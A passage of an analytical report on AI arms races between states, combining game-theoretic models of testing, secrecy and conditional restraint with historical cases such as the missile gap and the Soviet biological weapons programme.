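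In one example, the most powerful version a competitor has carries an 11% risk of disaster each time it is deployed, and the version below it carries 1%. A laggard at level 1 has no safer version, so it takes the 11% risk if it deploys at all. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy the same capability at a 1% risk. Catching up therefore makes the laggard safer, the opposite of what happens in the one-shot race.

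Whether the laggard gambles depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its inferior version would end the race. Stafford and colleagues find three outcomes, provided that the risks of deployment fall within certain ranges and progress is either slow enough or fast enough:

- If the product is no more than twice the risk of the safer version (2% in the example), nobody deploys before the technology is safe.
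- If it is somewhat higher, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- If it is higher still, the laggard deploys what it has, and the gap is more dangerous than a tie.

The worst case is thus a hostile state that is behind but still has a chance of catching up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly concludes that under some conditions the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

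Weak experimental evidence suggests that competitors take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Those who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. But this result was exploratory, found after neither preregistered hypothesis held up. The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a state that gambles with an untested weapon endangers other people too.

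In Stafford and colleagues' model, both states always know each other's level, so the model can't show whether secrecy would be better. It does show that learning about a gap can reassure one side and alarm the other. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a world without secrets, two hostile states that end up level would take fewer risks than if one were further behind, but a laggard that had been too weak for risks to be worthwhile could become strong enough to take them. The second effect comes from acquiring the rival's know-how. Figures on how far a rival's swarm can fly would show the laggard where it stands without helping it catch up.

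They also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one of them is behind. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions when they would otherwise have held back. This happens less at high enmity, because states desperate to win are already using their riskiest version, so any safety improvement reduces the danger.

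These results from Stafford and colleagues assume that the states coordinate on the safest equilibrium when several exist. Rivals who distrust each other may well fail to do so.

### Four cases from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with a table of technology races. The table sorts the races by what the states knew and how far the laggard was behind a capable leader, and shows the risk the laggard took in each race.

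| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| Public information | High: the space race | Low: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The pattern is the one they predict. Publicity makes close races dangerous, and secrecy makes distant ones dangerous.

The space race fits the model well on timing but less well on risk. In the model, a disaster harms every state equally, but an American rocket that failed on its launch pad did not harm the Soviet Union. According to a footnote in the paper, the space race probably carried less risk overall than many other technology races.

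South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from 1971 until it dismantled them in 1990–91. It put secrecy ahead of speed, refused international inspection of its reactors, and accepted an American embargo on nuclear fuel. It assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simple fission weapons. They argue that because nobody knew how far South Africa had got, no rival felt obliged to race it.

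South Africa's secrecy does not seem to fit the case of a small gap. The hostile powers that the paper names are the two superpowers, which had thousands of warheads, most of them far more powerful than anything South Africa could build. Neither would have sped up its own programme on learning that South Africa had six fission bombs. If secrecy helped South Africa, it probably did so by preventing isolation or retaliation, which the model leaves out, rather than by keeping a close rival from speeding up.

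In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind and built in a hurry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is offered as an example of the opposite, since most states know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb and held back, while North Korea, whose rivalries were more hostile, did not. But members of the treaty also get peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint, and risk punishment if they cheat. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this kind of bargain, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others. In this model, the laggard's restraint depends on what the leader shares, so knowing the size of the gap isn't enough to explain it.

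Each cell has only one case, so anything else unusual about that case could explain its result. The cases were also chosen to illustrate an existing model, and "risk" means something different in each one: a hurried launch, exposure to sanctions, a large build-up of missiles, a decision to build a bomb at all. I would treat the table as showing that the model's two effects are plausible, but not as a test of the model. The table gives no reason to prefer openness or secrecy in a new case.

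The table also leaves out decisiveness, which the paper illustrates with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American and British governments thought a bomb could be built soon, and secrecy and spending rose. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the first test went ahead after calculations made this look improbable but did not rule it out.

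This is what the model predicts when m rises, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised spending and secrecy anyway. According to a footnote in the paper, the project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which fits the model badly because competition can't explain those risks.

### Which military AI contests are decisive

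Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers know what extra effort will achieve, and low when they still have to search for an idea that works. But they also expect enmity, e, to be low for new versions of familiar weapons, so the effects on safety partly cancel out. For two evenly matched states, safety is 2/(em), so only the product of e and m matters. Both states test fully when m = 20 and e = 0.1, for example.

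The drone war in Ukraine shows why it helps to distinguish decisiveness from the stake in any one round. In late 2025 Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and broke into the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine switched many of its drones to thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA also quotes the analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate that each side responds to the other's drones within two weeks to three months. A small technical advantage made a large difference at once, which looks like high decisiveness, but the stake in any one round was low because the advantage lasted only weeks.

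Advantages may still add up. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that attack drones had not won air superiority for either side in Ukraine (Defense One, 2025). By the summer of 2026, Ukraine was retaking territory with combined air drones, ground robots, autonomy and swarming, according to Washington Technology's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026). Ukraine's gains look more like the result of many rounds of adaptation than of a single lead, and a state in such a contest has to keep its systems working from one round to the next.

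Much more general AI could be different. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. That would be a race with high m and high e, where publishing capabilities is most dangerous when two states are close. Emery and colleagues saw that such a race could arise if developers can reach transformative AI just by running known methods on more computing power, because everybody could then tell what a lead is worth.

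In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be enough to overpower a rival. Very advanced AI might overpower a rival that has today's systems, but not one that is a single step behind. Getting further ahead is difficult because a rival can steal the leading model, copy it by training on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre. They admit that none of this is conclusive, and that self-improving AI could open a large gap quickly. Even then, they argue, rapid development would make the leading state more likely to lose control of its systems, and with them its advantage.

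States act on their beliefs about decisiveness, even when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose two evenly matched states with an enmity of 0.9 are in a race whose decisiveness, m, is really 3. If they know this, each chooses a safety level of 0.74. If both think m is 6, each chooses 0.37, and the risk rises from 26% to 63% although neither has learned anything about the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds the same tendency in the choice between racing and pausing, where moderate uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. A government that talks up a coming breakthrough can therefore make its rivals less careful without revealing anything about its own capability.

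## How secrecy about testing leads to worst-case assumptions

A state can also be wrong about how carefully its rival tests. Race models usually rule this out by assumption, but a defence ministry that can't see a rival's testing has to guess.

### From an unseen test to a shorter one

Suppose State A and State B are both developing swarms and intend to test them for the full six months. A's analysts look for signs of B's testing and find none. They would find none whether B was skipping its tests or running them in simulation or on a closed range.

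A's planners still have to guess whether B is testing its swarm carefully. If they wrongly assume that it is, B's swarm reaches the border first and A may lose a battle. If they wrongly assume that B is rushing, A rushes for nothing, and perhaps nobody will ever know. The first mistake looks worse, so the planners assume that B is skipping tests and cut their own testing to two months.

B's analysts now see A deploy a swarm four months earlier than they expected. They can't see that A tested it for two months, so they conclude that A never meant to test properly. B then cuts its testing too. When B's swarm also arrives early, A's planners take this as proof that they were right about B, although B started cutting its testing only in response to A.

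This is a version of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and their reactions leave everybody worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. Well-tested weapons can also look the same as poorly tested ones, so even if A could tell that B's swarm was purely defensive, it couldn't tell whether the swarm was safe.

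*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on military ethics, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse. Rivals can't see the software that determines how a weapon uses AI, and any assessment of that software soon goes out of date. States also have little shared experience of AI weapons on which to base their expectations, and a state may fear that an enemy operating at machine speed would leave it no time to respond. The article concludes that states could rush to deploy such weapons without enough testing, but it gives no example of a state that has done so.

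Planning for the worst has respectable defenders. McNamara (1967), then US defense secretary, argued in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". He thought the Soviet Union was probably not trying to acquire the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called the question irrelevant in a sense, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended. Good news about a rival does little to change the plans of someone who reasons this way. Wrongly assuming the worst about a rival's missiles mainly wastes money on missiles that nobody needed, but a state that assumes the worst about a rival's testing and hurries in response makes its own weapons less safe.

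### What a wrong guess does to a state's own testing

The logistic model, in which luck affects who wins, can show how large this effect might be. The figures below were calculated for this report and don't come from the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Let A's safety be s_i, let s_j be the safety that A believes B has chosen, and let P be A's chance of winning. If A raises its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains εP, because its system is safer in the races it wins. But A also becomes slower, and its chance of winning falls by mP(1 − P)ε. Each win that it loses in this way costs it s_i − (1 − e)s_j. The gain and the cost balance when

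s_i = (1 − e)s_j + 1/(m(1 − P)).

P depends on both safety levels, so solving this takes some trial and error. The results below assume equal capabilities, a decisiveness of m = 5 and an enmity of e = 0.9.

| Safety level A believes B has chosen | Safety level A chooses |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.26 |

The equilibrium is 0.44, where both states' beliefs are correct. A state that thinks its rival is careless takes about half as much care as one that thinks its rival is careful (0.33 versus 0.67), even though neither side's capability has changed.

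Most of this difference comes from speed. A rival that skips tests gains a lead equal to the time it saves, which accounts for 0.28 of the 0.34. The other 0.06 arises because a careless rival's victory is more likely to end in disaster, and so is worth less to A. At this level of enmity, information about B's testing is useful to A mainly because it helps A estimate B's timetable.

The same formula shows that the effect of a single false alarm fades if each state can see what the other is doing from then on. Suppose A wrongly believes that B's safety is 0.2 and lowers its own to 0.33. B responds with 0.38, A with 0.41 and B with 0.43, and both soon return to 0.44. They recover because the best response to a careless rival in this range is to be slightly less careless than it is.

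Suppose each state always assumes its rival is half as careful as it really is. In this model, both states' safety levels fall from 0.44 to 0.34, then settle at 0.31, and the risk of disaster rises from 56% to 69%. The first wrong guess causes most of that increase, and the reactions to it add only a little. Mutual suspicion keeps safety lower, though not at zero, for as long as neither state can see enough to correct its guess.

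Under the model's payoffs, suspecting a careful rival was worse than trusting a careless one, but A's planners assumed the opposite.

| B's real safety | What A believes | A's choice | A's payoff | A's payoff if it had known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

A loses 0.05 by trusting a careless rival and 0.16 by suspecting a careful one. The second loss is larger because A has a good chance of a safe outcome when B is careful, and rushing removes much of that chance. When B is careless, A's prospects are poor whatever it does.

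The planners would be right to assume the worst if they cared little about accidents. Suppose they value a safe win at 1, a win with an accident at 0.8, and any defeat at 0. Trusting a careless rival then loses them 0.16, while suspecting a careful one loses them only 0.01. The usual case for assuming the worst about a rival's testing therefore depends on treating one's own accidents as minor. A ministry may treat them that way if it expects blame for losing a war and hopes to keep its accidents quiet, but its view is a poor guide to the country's interests.

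### The missile gap

The best-known worst-case assumption of the Cold War was about intercontinental missiles. In October 1957, the month Sputnik was launched, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

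American intelligence had little evidence to check the boast against. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes how its estimates went wrong. In December 1957 analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. They still had no firm evidence that the Soviets had deployed any missiles in the field, but Soviet security was so tight and the country so large that they didn't conclude there were none.

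Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, told The Real News Network that General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, believed in August 1961 that the Soviet Union already had 1,000 missiles. Ellsberg said he heard this at the command's headquarters that month.

New intelligence ended the argument within weeks. The September 1961 estimate, published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. Even 10 was too high. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first intercontinental missile on only four launchers, all at one site.

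| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957, what the Soviets could have by 1960–61 | 500 |
| February 1960, what they would probably have in mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| General Power's belief in August 1961, as Ellsberg heard it | 1,000 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 |
| September 1961, agreed estimate | 10–25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

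The United States had about 40 missiles in 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Arms Control Association says the United States never had fewer missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

Until January 1960, the intelligence figures given to Congress described how many missiles the Soviets could build if they tried. Part of the error came from politicians comparing these figures with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. This method assumed the worst case about the Soviets, even when the people using it were not especially frightened.

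The higher numbers also suited some of the people who used them. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, regularly gave the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy preferred its figures when he ran for president in 1960. The Arms Control Association's account does not claim that either acted in bad faith, but secrecy let them choose among estimates. If there had been photographs of most of the launch sites, the Air Force could hardly have argued that there were hundreds of missiles.

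The missile gap is a case of secrecy about capability. American intelligence could see Soviet testing fairly well, but not production and deployment. In a draft briefing from February 1961, reproduced in the CIA file, the analyst Sherman Kent was confident that the United States had detected virtually all successful Soviet launches from the test range, and knew something about the failures. The visible tests may even have contributed to the overestimate, because they showed a powerful, reliable missile and gave little hint that it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. A state that publishes test results while hiding how many systems it has could cause the same kind of alarm.

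The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that the gap was false. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American force at over 1,000 missiles by 1965. This date looks a little early, since McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers in September 1967, along with 656 launchers on submarines. Either way, most of the build-up came after the correction, so the false estimates may have started it but can't explain why it continued.

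There are some signs of the last step, in which the rival sees its own fears confirmed. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara wrote that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as the Americans viewed theirs. He thought this was why the Soviets were putting new missiles in hardened, widely spaced silos and taking an interest in mobile ones. This reaction was partly reassuring, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early, but a rushed drone swarm does not have this benefit.

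The atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons come closer than the missile gap to showing that fear of a rival made anyone test less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite evidence that scientists in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme gave the danger of a rival catching up as a reason for putting performance ahead of safety. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

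### Did Soviet planners believe in a hidden American programme?

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles soon afterwards. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but, at American and Soviet insistence, has no provision for inspections. One possible explanation is that Soviet planners thought the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret.

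American deception gave the Soviets a reason to think that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how the FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that an offensive programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by mid-year.

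Many people inside the Soviet biological weapons programme believed there was an American one. Former weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them the United States was still working on such weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov was second in command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he recalled that he "strongly believed" in the American programme until he toured its former sites in 1991 and found them abandoned.

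It is less clear that the belief drove the decision. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same, according to a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the much larger decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Soviet diplomats and senior scientists in the programme. The deception does not appear in the Central Committee documents he obtained, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

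Soviet intelligence also never found where the supposed American work was going on. Alibekov later inferred from this that the most senior officials must have known all along that there was no serious American programme, and that people like him were "victims of our own gullibility", in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*. He was guessing at what his superiors knew, but an incident on the 1991 tour supports his guess. According to Frontline, a Soviet general told his subordinates in the visiting group that he would fire them if they found no evidence of an American offensive programme.

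The worst-case assumption in this case seems to have come from above. The people who ran the programme wanted it to continue, and a hidden American threat justified it to the people who did the work. Secrecy meant that nobody lower down could check whether the threat was real. American openness could achieve only so much, because tours of facilities would not persuade a general who threatened to dismiss anyone who reported good news. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited American facilities that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

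The programme killed Soviet citizens when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Alibekov puts the number of deaths at between 65 and 100.

### What the United States and China assume about each other

There is very little public evidence of what American and Chinese analysts assume about how the other country tests military AI. The closest American example is a remark by Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's former AI chief, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought the Pentagon was not yet well prepared to test AI, but that "there's nobody better in the world" at testing in general than the American military services.

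An official who believes that American testers are the best in the world must also believe that China tests less well, but Shanahan didn't say how he would know. He was also talking about long experience with aircraft and conventional software, which may not carry over to systems that change every few hours. A Chinese analyst who reads that American testers are the best in the world but not ready for AI could be reassured or worried.

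Shanahan's fear that competition with China would put pressure on testing is evidence for one step of the mechanism, since he ran the office concerned. But the pressure he described comes from China's speed, and a planner could feel it even while believing that China tests every system thoroughly. If most American planners think this way, learning more about Chinese testing would help less than the argument so far suggests.

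Transparency about testing might still help somewhat when a state knows it is behind. Suppose A correctly believes its rival is half a point, or three months, ahead in capability. With the same m and e as before, A chooses a safety level of 0.23 if it thinks the rival's is 0.2, and 0.40 if it thinks the rival's is 0.8. A chooses more safety in the second case because a careful rival is slower than a careless one.

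Public statements tend to reinforce worst-case assumptions. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns governments against describing AI as a source of decisive advantage or talking about an "AI arms race", because rivals may conclude that they have to deploy as soon as possible. Vladimir Putin described AI as a source of such an advantage in 2017, when he said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Statements like this are much easier to find than evidence about testing, so an analyst trying to judge a rival's intentions will mostly find alarming signs.

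### When doubt does no harm, and when the fear is right

In the logistic model, assuming that a rival doesn't test makes a side less careful, but being unsure how carefully the rival tests makes it more careful. Suppose A thinks B's safety is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A gets its best average payoff by choosing a safety of 0.61. If A knew that B's safety was 0.5, it would choose 0.48. If B turns out to be careless, A will probably lose the race unless it becomes very careless too. A's choice therefore matters most if B is careful, and in that case being careful improves A's payoff.

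This works unless A is very pessimistic. If A is 80% sure that B is careless, it should still choose about 0.45, close to the equilibrium level. Its choice drops to 0.33 only when it treats B's carelessness as certain. A ministry that gave its planners a range of possibilities, with an honest estimate of how likely each one was, would therefore avoid much of the harm, even if it learned nothing new about its rival.

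A planner can also regard a rival's skipped tests as a weakness. In the State Department estimate of September 1961, American analysts considered whether the Soviets might put their new missiles on launchers in early 1962, before testing them thoroughly. They judged that the Soviets couldn't have much confidence in the reliability or accuracy of such a force. If B's untested swarm is likely to fail in fog, A has less reason to hurry. The logistic model leaves this out because it treats every shortcut as a gain in speed that improves the chance of winning.

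Some fears are also accurate. The estimate that sharply reduced the count of Soviet intercontinental missiles confirmed an earlier count of about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. The Air Force was badly wrong about the number of intercontinental launchers in 1961, but its forecast for later years was closer. It expected about 250 by mid-1963, and the later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and at 250 to 350 a year later.

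The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that Americans had learned the wrong lesson from the missile gap. They had overestimated Soviet deployments for about three years, then underestimated them for far longer. He also noted that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen since the plateau of 1956–61, which is hard to reconcile with an arms race driven by fear. Wohlstetter was arguing against people who wanted to restrain American weapons programmes, and falling budgets don't rule out worst-case thinking in individual decisions. But his evidence counts against the idea that secrecy always leads states to overestimate their rivals. Analysts embarrassed by one overestimate may overcorrect.

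The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a justified suspicion. By 1990 it had between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, all in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to write. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to close it down. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed, as a leader without such a programme would also have done.

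## How seeing a rival's conduct can support restraint

Drone swarms are developed in generations, so a state that learns this year that its rival skipped its tests can respond next year. A rival that expects this response has a reason not to skip them. *Conditional restraint* means holding back for as long as the other side visibly does the same. It works only if a state discovers a breach before its rival has benefited from it.

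### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the two-player race game with a 30% chance that cutting tests ends in disaster, each state gets 59 if both test, 47.6 if both cut testing, and 85.1 if it cuts while its rival tests. If they play only once, both cut testing. Now suppose that A and B play once for each generation of swarm, and that each values the next generation's payoff at 90% of the current one's. Both follow a *grim trigger*, which means that each tests fully until it finds that the other has cut its testing, then cuts its own for good.

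If both keep testing, each gets 59 per generation, which is worth 590 in total. If A cuts testing and B finds out after one generation, A gets 85.1 once and 47.6 from then on, which is worth about 514. A keeps getting 85.1 until B finds out, so a breach discovered after three generations is worth 578 to A, and one discovered after four is worth 605, more than the 590 A gets by testing.

The same arithmetic gives very different answers at other levels of risk.

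| Chance that cutting ends in disaster | Generations a breach can stay hidden without paying off |
|---|---|
| 10% | None, even if B finds out after one |
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 40% | 7 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 60% | Any number |

At a 10% risk, both states do better if both cut testing, so they have no restraint to enforce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the source of these payoffs, mutual testing becomes the better outcome at a risk of about 13%. At 60%, testing is the best response to a rival that tests, even in a single round. Between these levels, restraint depends on how soon a state discovers its rival's breach.

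### Racing, pacing and the observation lag

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out a similar result for two competitors that can change speed at any moment. The competitors in the model are profit-seeking firms, and a footnote suggests only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each competitor chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both competitors are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both sides' payoffs. The *hazard*, λ, is the rate at which disaster strikes. For example,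 a hazard of 0.4 means a 33% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

Until then, a competitor's payoff at each moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

so α measures what it gains from its own progress and β what it loses from its rival's. It discounts the future at a rate r. *Pacing* means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold.

Suppose g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.5 and r = 1, and the hazard λ is the same at any height above the threshold. If both sides pace forever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 1.33. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r − α + β + λ), or 1.11 when λ = 0.4. Both sides are better off if both pace than if both race, but each might do better still by racing while the other paces.

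The *observation lag*, L, limits how long that can last. If A secretly speeds up, B sees nothing for a time L and keeps pacing, then starts to race too. By then A is ahead by (1 − g)L. It keeps this lead for good, because B can't go faster than full speed. With the numbers above, A's payoff from the breach is

1/(0.25 + λ) − [1/(0.25 + λ) − 1/(0.5 + λ)] × exp(−(0.25 + λ)L).

If B detects A's breach with no lag, the breach is worth the same to A as mutual racing. As the lag grows, the breach's value approaches 1/(0.25 + λ), which is what A would get if B never found out. Restraint can last as long as the breach is worth no more than 1.33.

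| Hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff from a breach hidden for 1 unit of time | Longest lag that permits restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.72 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.18 | Any |

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.25 here, a competitor gains by racing even if its rival sees this immediately and races too, so no detection lag is short enough to sustain restraint. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, or 0.5 here, restraint can hold however long the lag, because a competitor whose rival paces wouldn't want to race even if nobody ever noticed. Monitoring makes a difference only between these two values, where the danger is serious but not enough to deter racing by itself.

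The unit of time has no fixed length. At r = 1, it is the time over which a future payoff loses 63% of its value, and over which a competitor that races while its rival stands still multiplies its own payoff by 2.7. A lag of 0.29 is therefore nearly three years if the unit is ten years, or three and a half months if the unit is one year. Faster-moving technology also requires a shorter lag as measured in these units. If progress by either side mattered 20% more (α = 1.2 and β = 0.6), the longest lag that supports restraint at a hazard of 0.4 would fall from 1.13 to 0.54.

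For states, β is probably much closer to α than it is for firms, because a good part of what one state gains in security the other loses. A higher β makes restraint easier to sustain. In the example, raising it to 0.9 lengthens the longest lag at a hazard of 0.3 from 0.29 to 0.77. A race that leaves both sides level then gains them almost nothing, so the prospect of one deters them more. Governments may also care about the harm a disaster does to their citizens, whereas the firms in the model care only about lost profits. The paper notes that restraint is easier to sustain if competitors take such wider losses into account.

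A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint. With any lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a competitor that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by holding back. In one of the paper's examples without a lag, if the rival never slows down, a competitor that is slightly ahead gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race.

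The model also assumes that each side sees exactly what the other did once the lag has passed. Under a grim trigger, a single mistaken report would end restraint for good, and the missile gap shows how large such mistakes can be. If each side instead punished for a limited time and then returned to restraint, restraint would better survive such errors, but the threat of punishment would deter less.

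### Stopping first, and stopping together

Fudenberg and Koh studied a harsher situation two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Two competitors advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Disaster can strike only while at least one of them is still advancing. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop if its rival stopped there too. A competitor can safely stop at that point because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

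In their second version, the news takes a random time to arrive. Whoever stops first then falls behind until the rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the news is slow enough, neither wants to go first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In an example with constant hazard, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

With r = 1, α = 1, β = 0.5 and a hazard of 1.5, the limit on the monitoring delay is one unit of time. As in the later paper, the limit is longer when the technology is more dangerous. If the delay is shorter than the limit, both competitors eventually stop, but each would still rather stop second, so they go somewhat past the safe stopping point. Once monitoring is fast, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

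Faster news can backfire when the two sides don't trust each other. Suppose each side thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. They could agree to stop together on a set date, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Quick news makes stopping first safer, but it also means a side loses little by continuing past the agreed date to check whether its rival has stopped. If both do this, neither stops. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give the following results for the same numbers.

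| Average delay before a stop becomes visible | Result at 50% trust |
|---|---|
| More than 0.67 | Both may stop on the agreed date, or both may race until disaster |
| Between 0.33 and 0.67 | Both always race until disaster |
| Less than 0.33 | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing is no longer certain |

Even with instant news, two competitors who are both willing to stop could race forever, with a probability of up to 11%, because neither knows that the other is willing. In this example, the trap exists when trust is between 40% and 56%. In the example that Fudenberg and Koh plot, where the competitors are far more patient, it exists only between about 7% and 12%. The trap may therefore be rare, but it is a reason to doubt that every improvement in monitoring makes a joint moratorium safer.

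A state that pauses a weapons programme can usually restart it, so the assumption that stopping is permanent fits poorly here. Fudenberg and Koh expect that reversible stopping would widen the range of outcomes. The threat to resume could support an earlier stop, or it could keep a race going longer than it otherwise would.

### Positions and movements

Both papers favour openness about capability, whereas the one-shot model warns against it when two bitter rivals are close. They differ mostly because of what an observer learns. In the one-shot race, each state receives its capability by chance, so a rival that sees it learns where it stands but nothing about how the other state behaves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability is the running total of past decisions, so a rival that sees a jump learns that a competitor sped up. When the paper adds a lag in observation, the competitors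 also start level and know it, so the lag hides only what they have done since.

It can therefore be dangerous for two states to learn how their capabilities compare, but useful for them to see each other's later improvements. If A and B don't know how their swarms compare, publishing ranges and swarm sizes might show them that they are level and tempt both to cut their tests. If they already know that they are level, hiding the next improvement doesn't protect either of them from that temptation and makes a breach more advantageous.

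A state could try to reveal that its capabilities are advancing without revealing how advanced they are. For example, it could give notice before it fields a new generation of swarm, without saying what the swarm can do. The rival might still work that out once the swarm is in the field, but the notice would give the rival a chance to respond in time.

The models also differ in how much a small lead matters. In the one-shot race without luck, a state with a small lead wins everything, which is why states are in the most danger when they are level. In the repeated model, a small lead brings a slightly better payoff, and level competitors are the ones who can pace together. Under the pacing strategy, a follower races until it catches up, while a leader that isn't too far above the threshold waits for it, which is hard to imagine a defence ministry doing.

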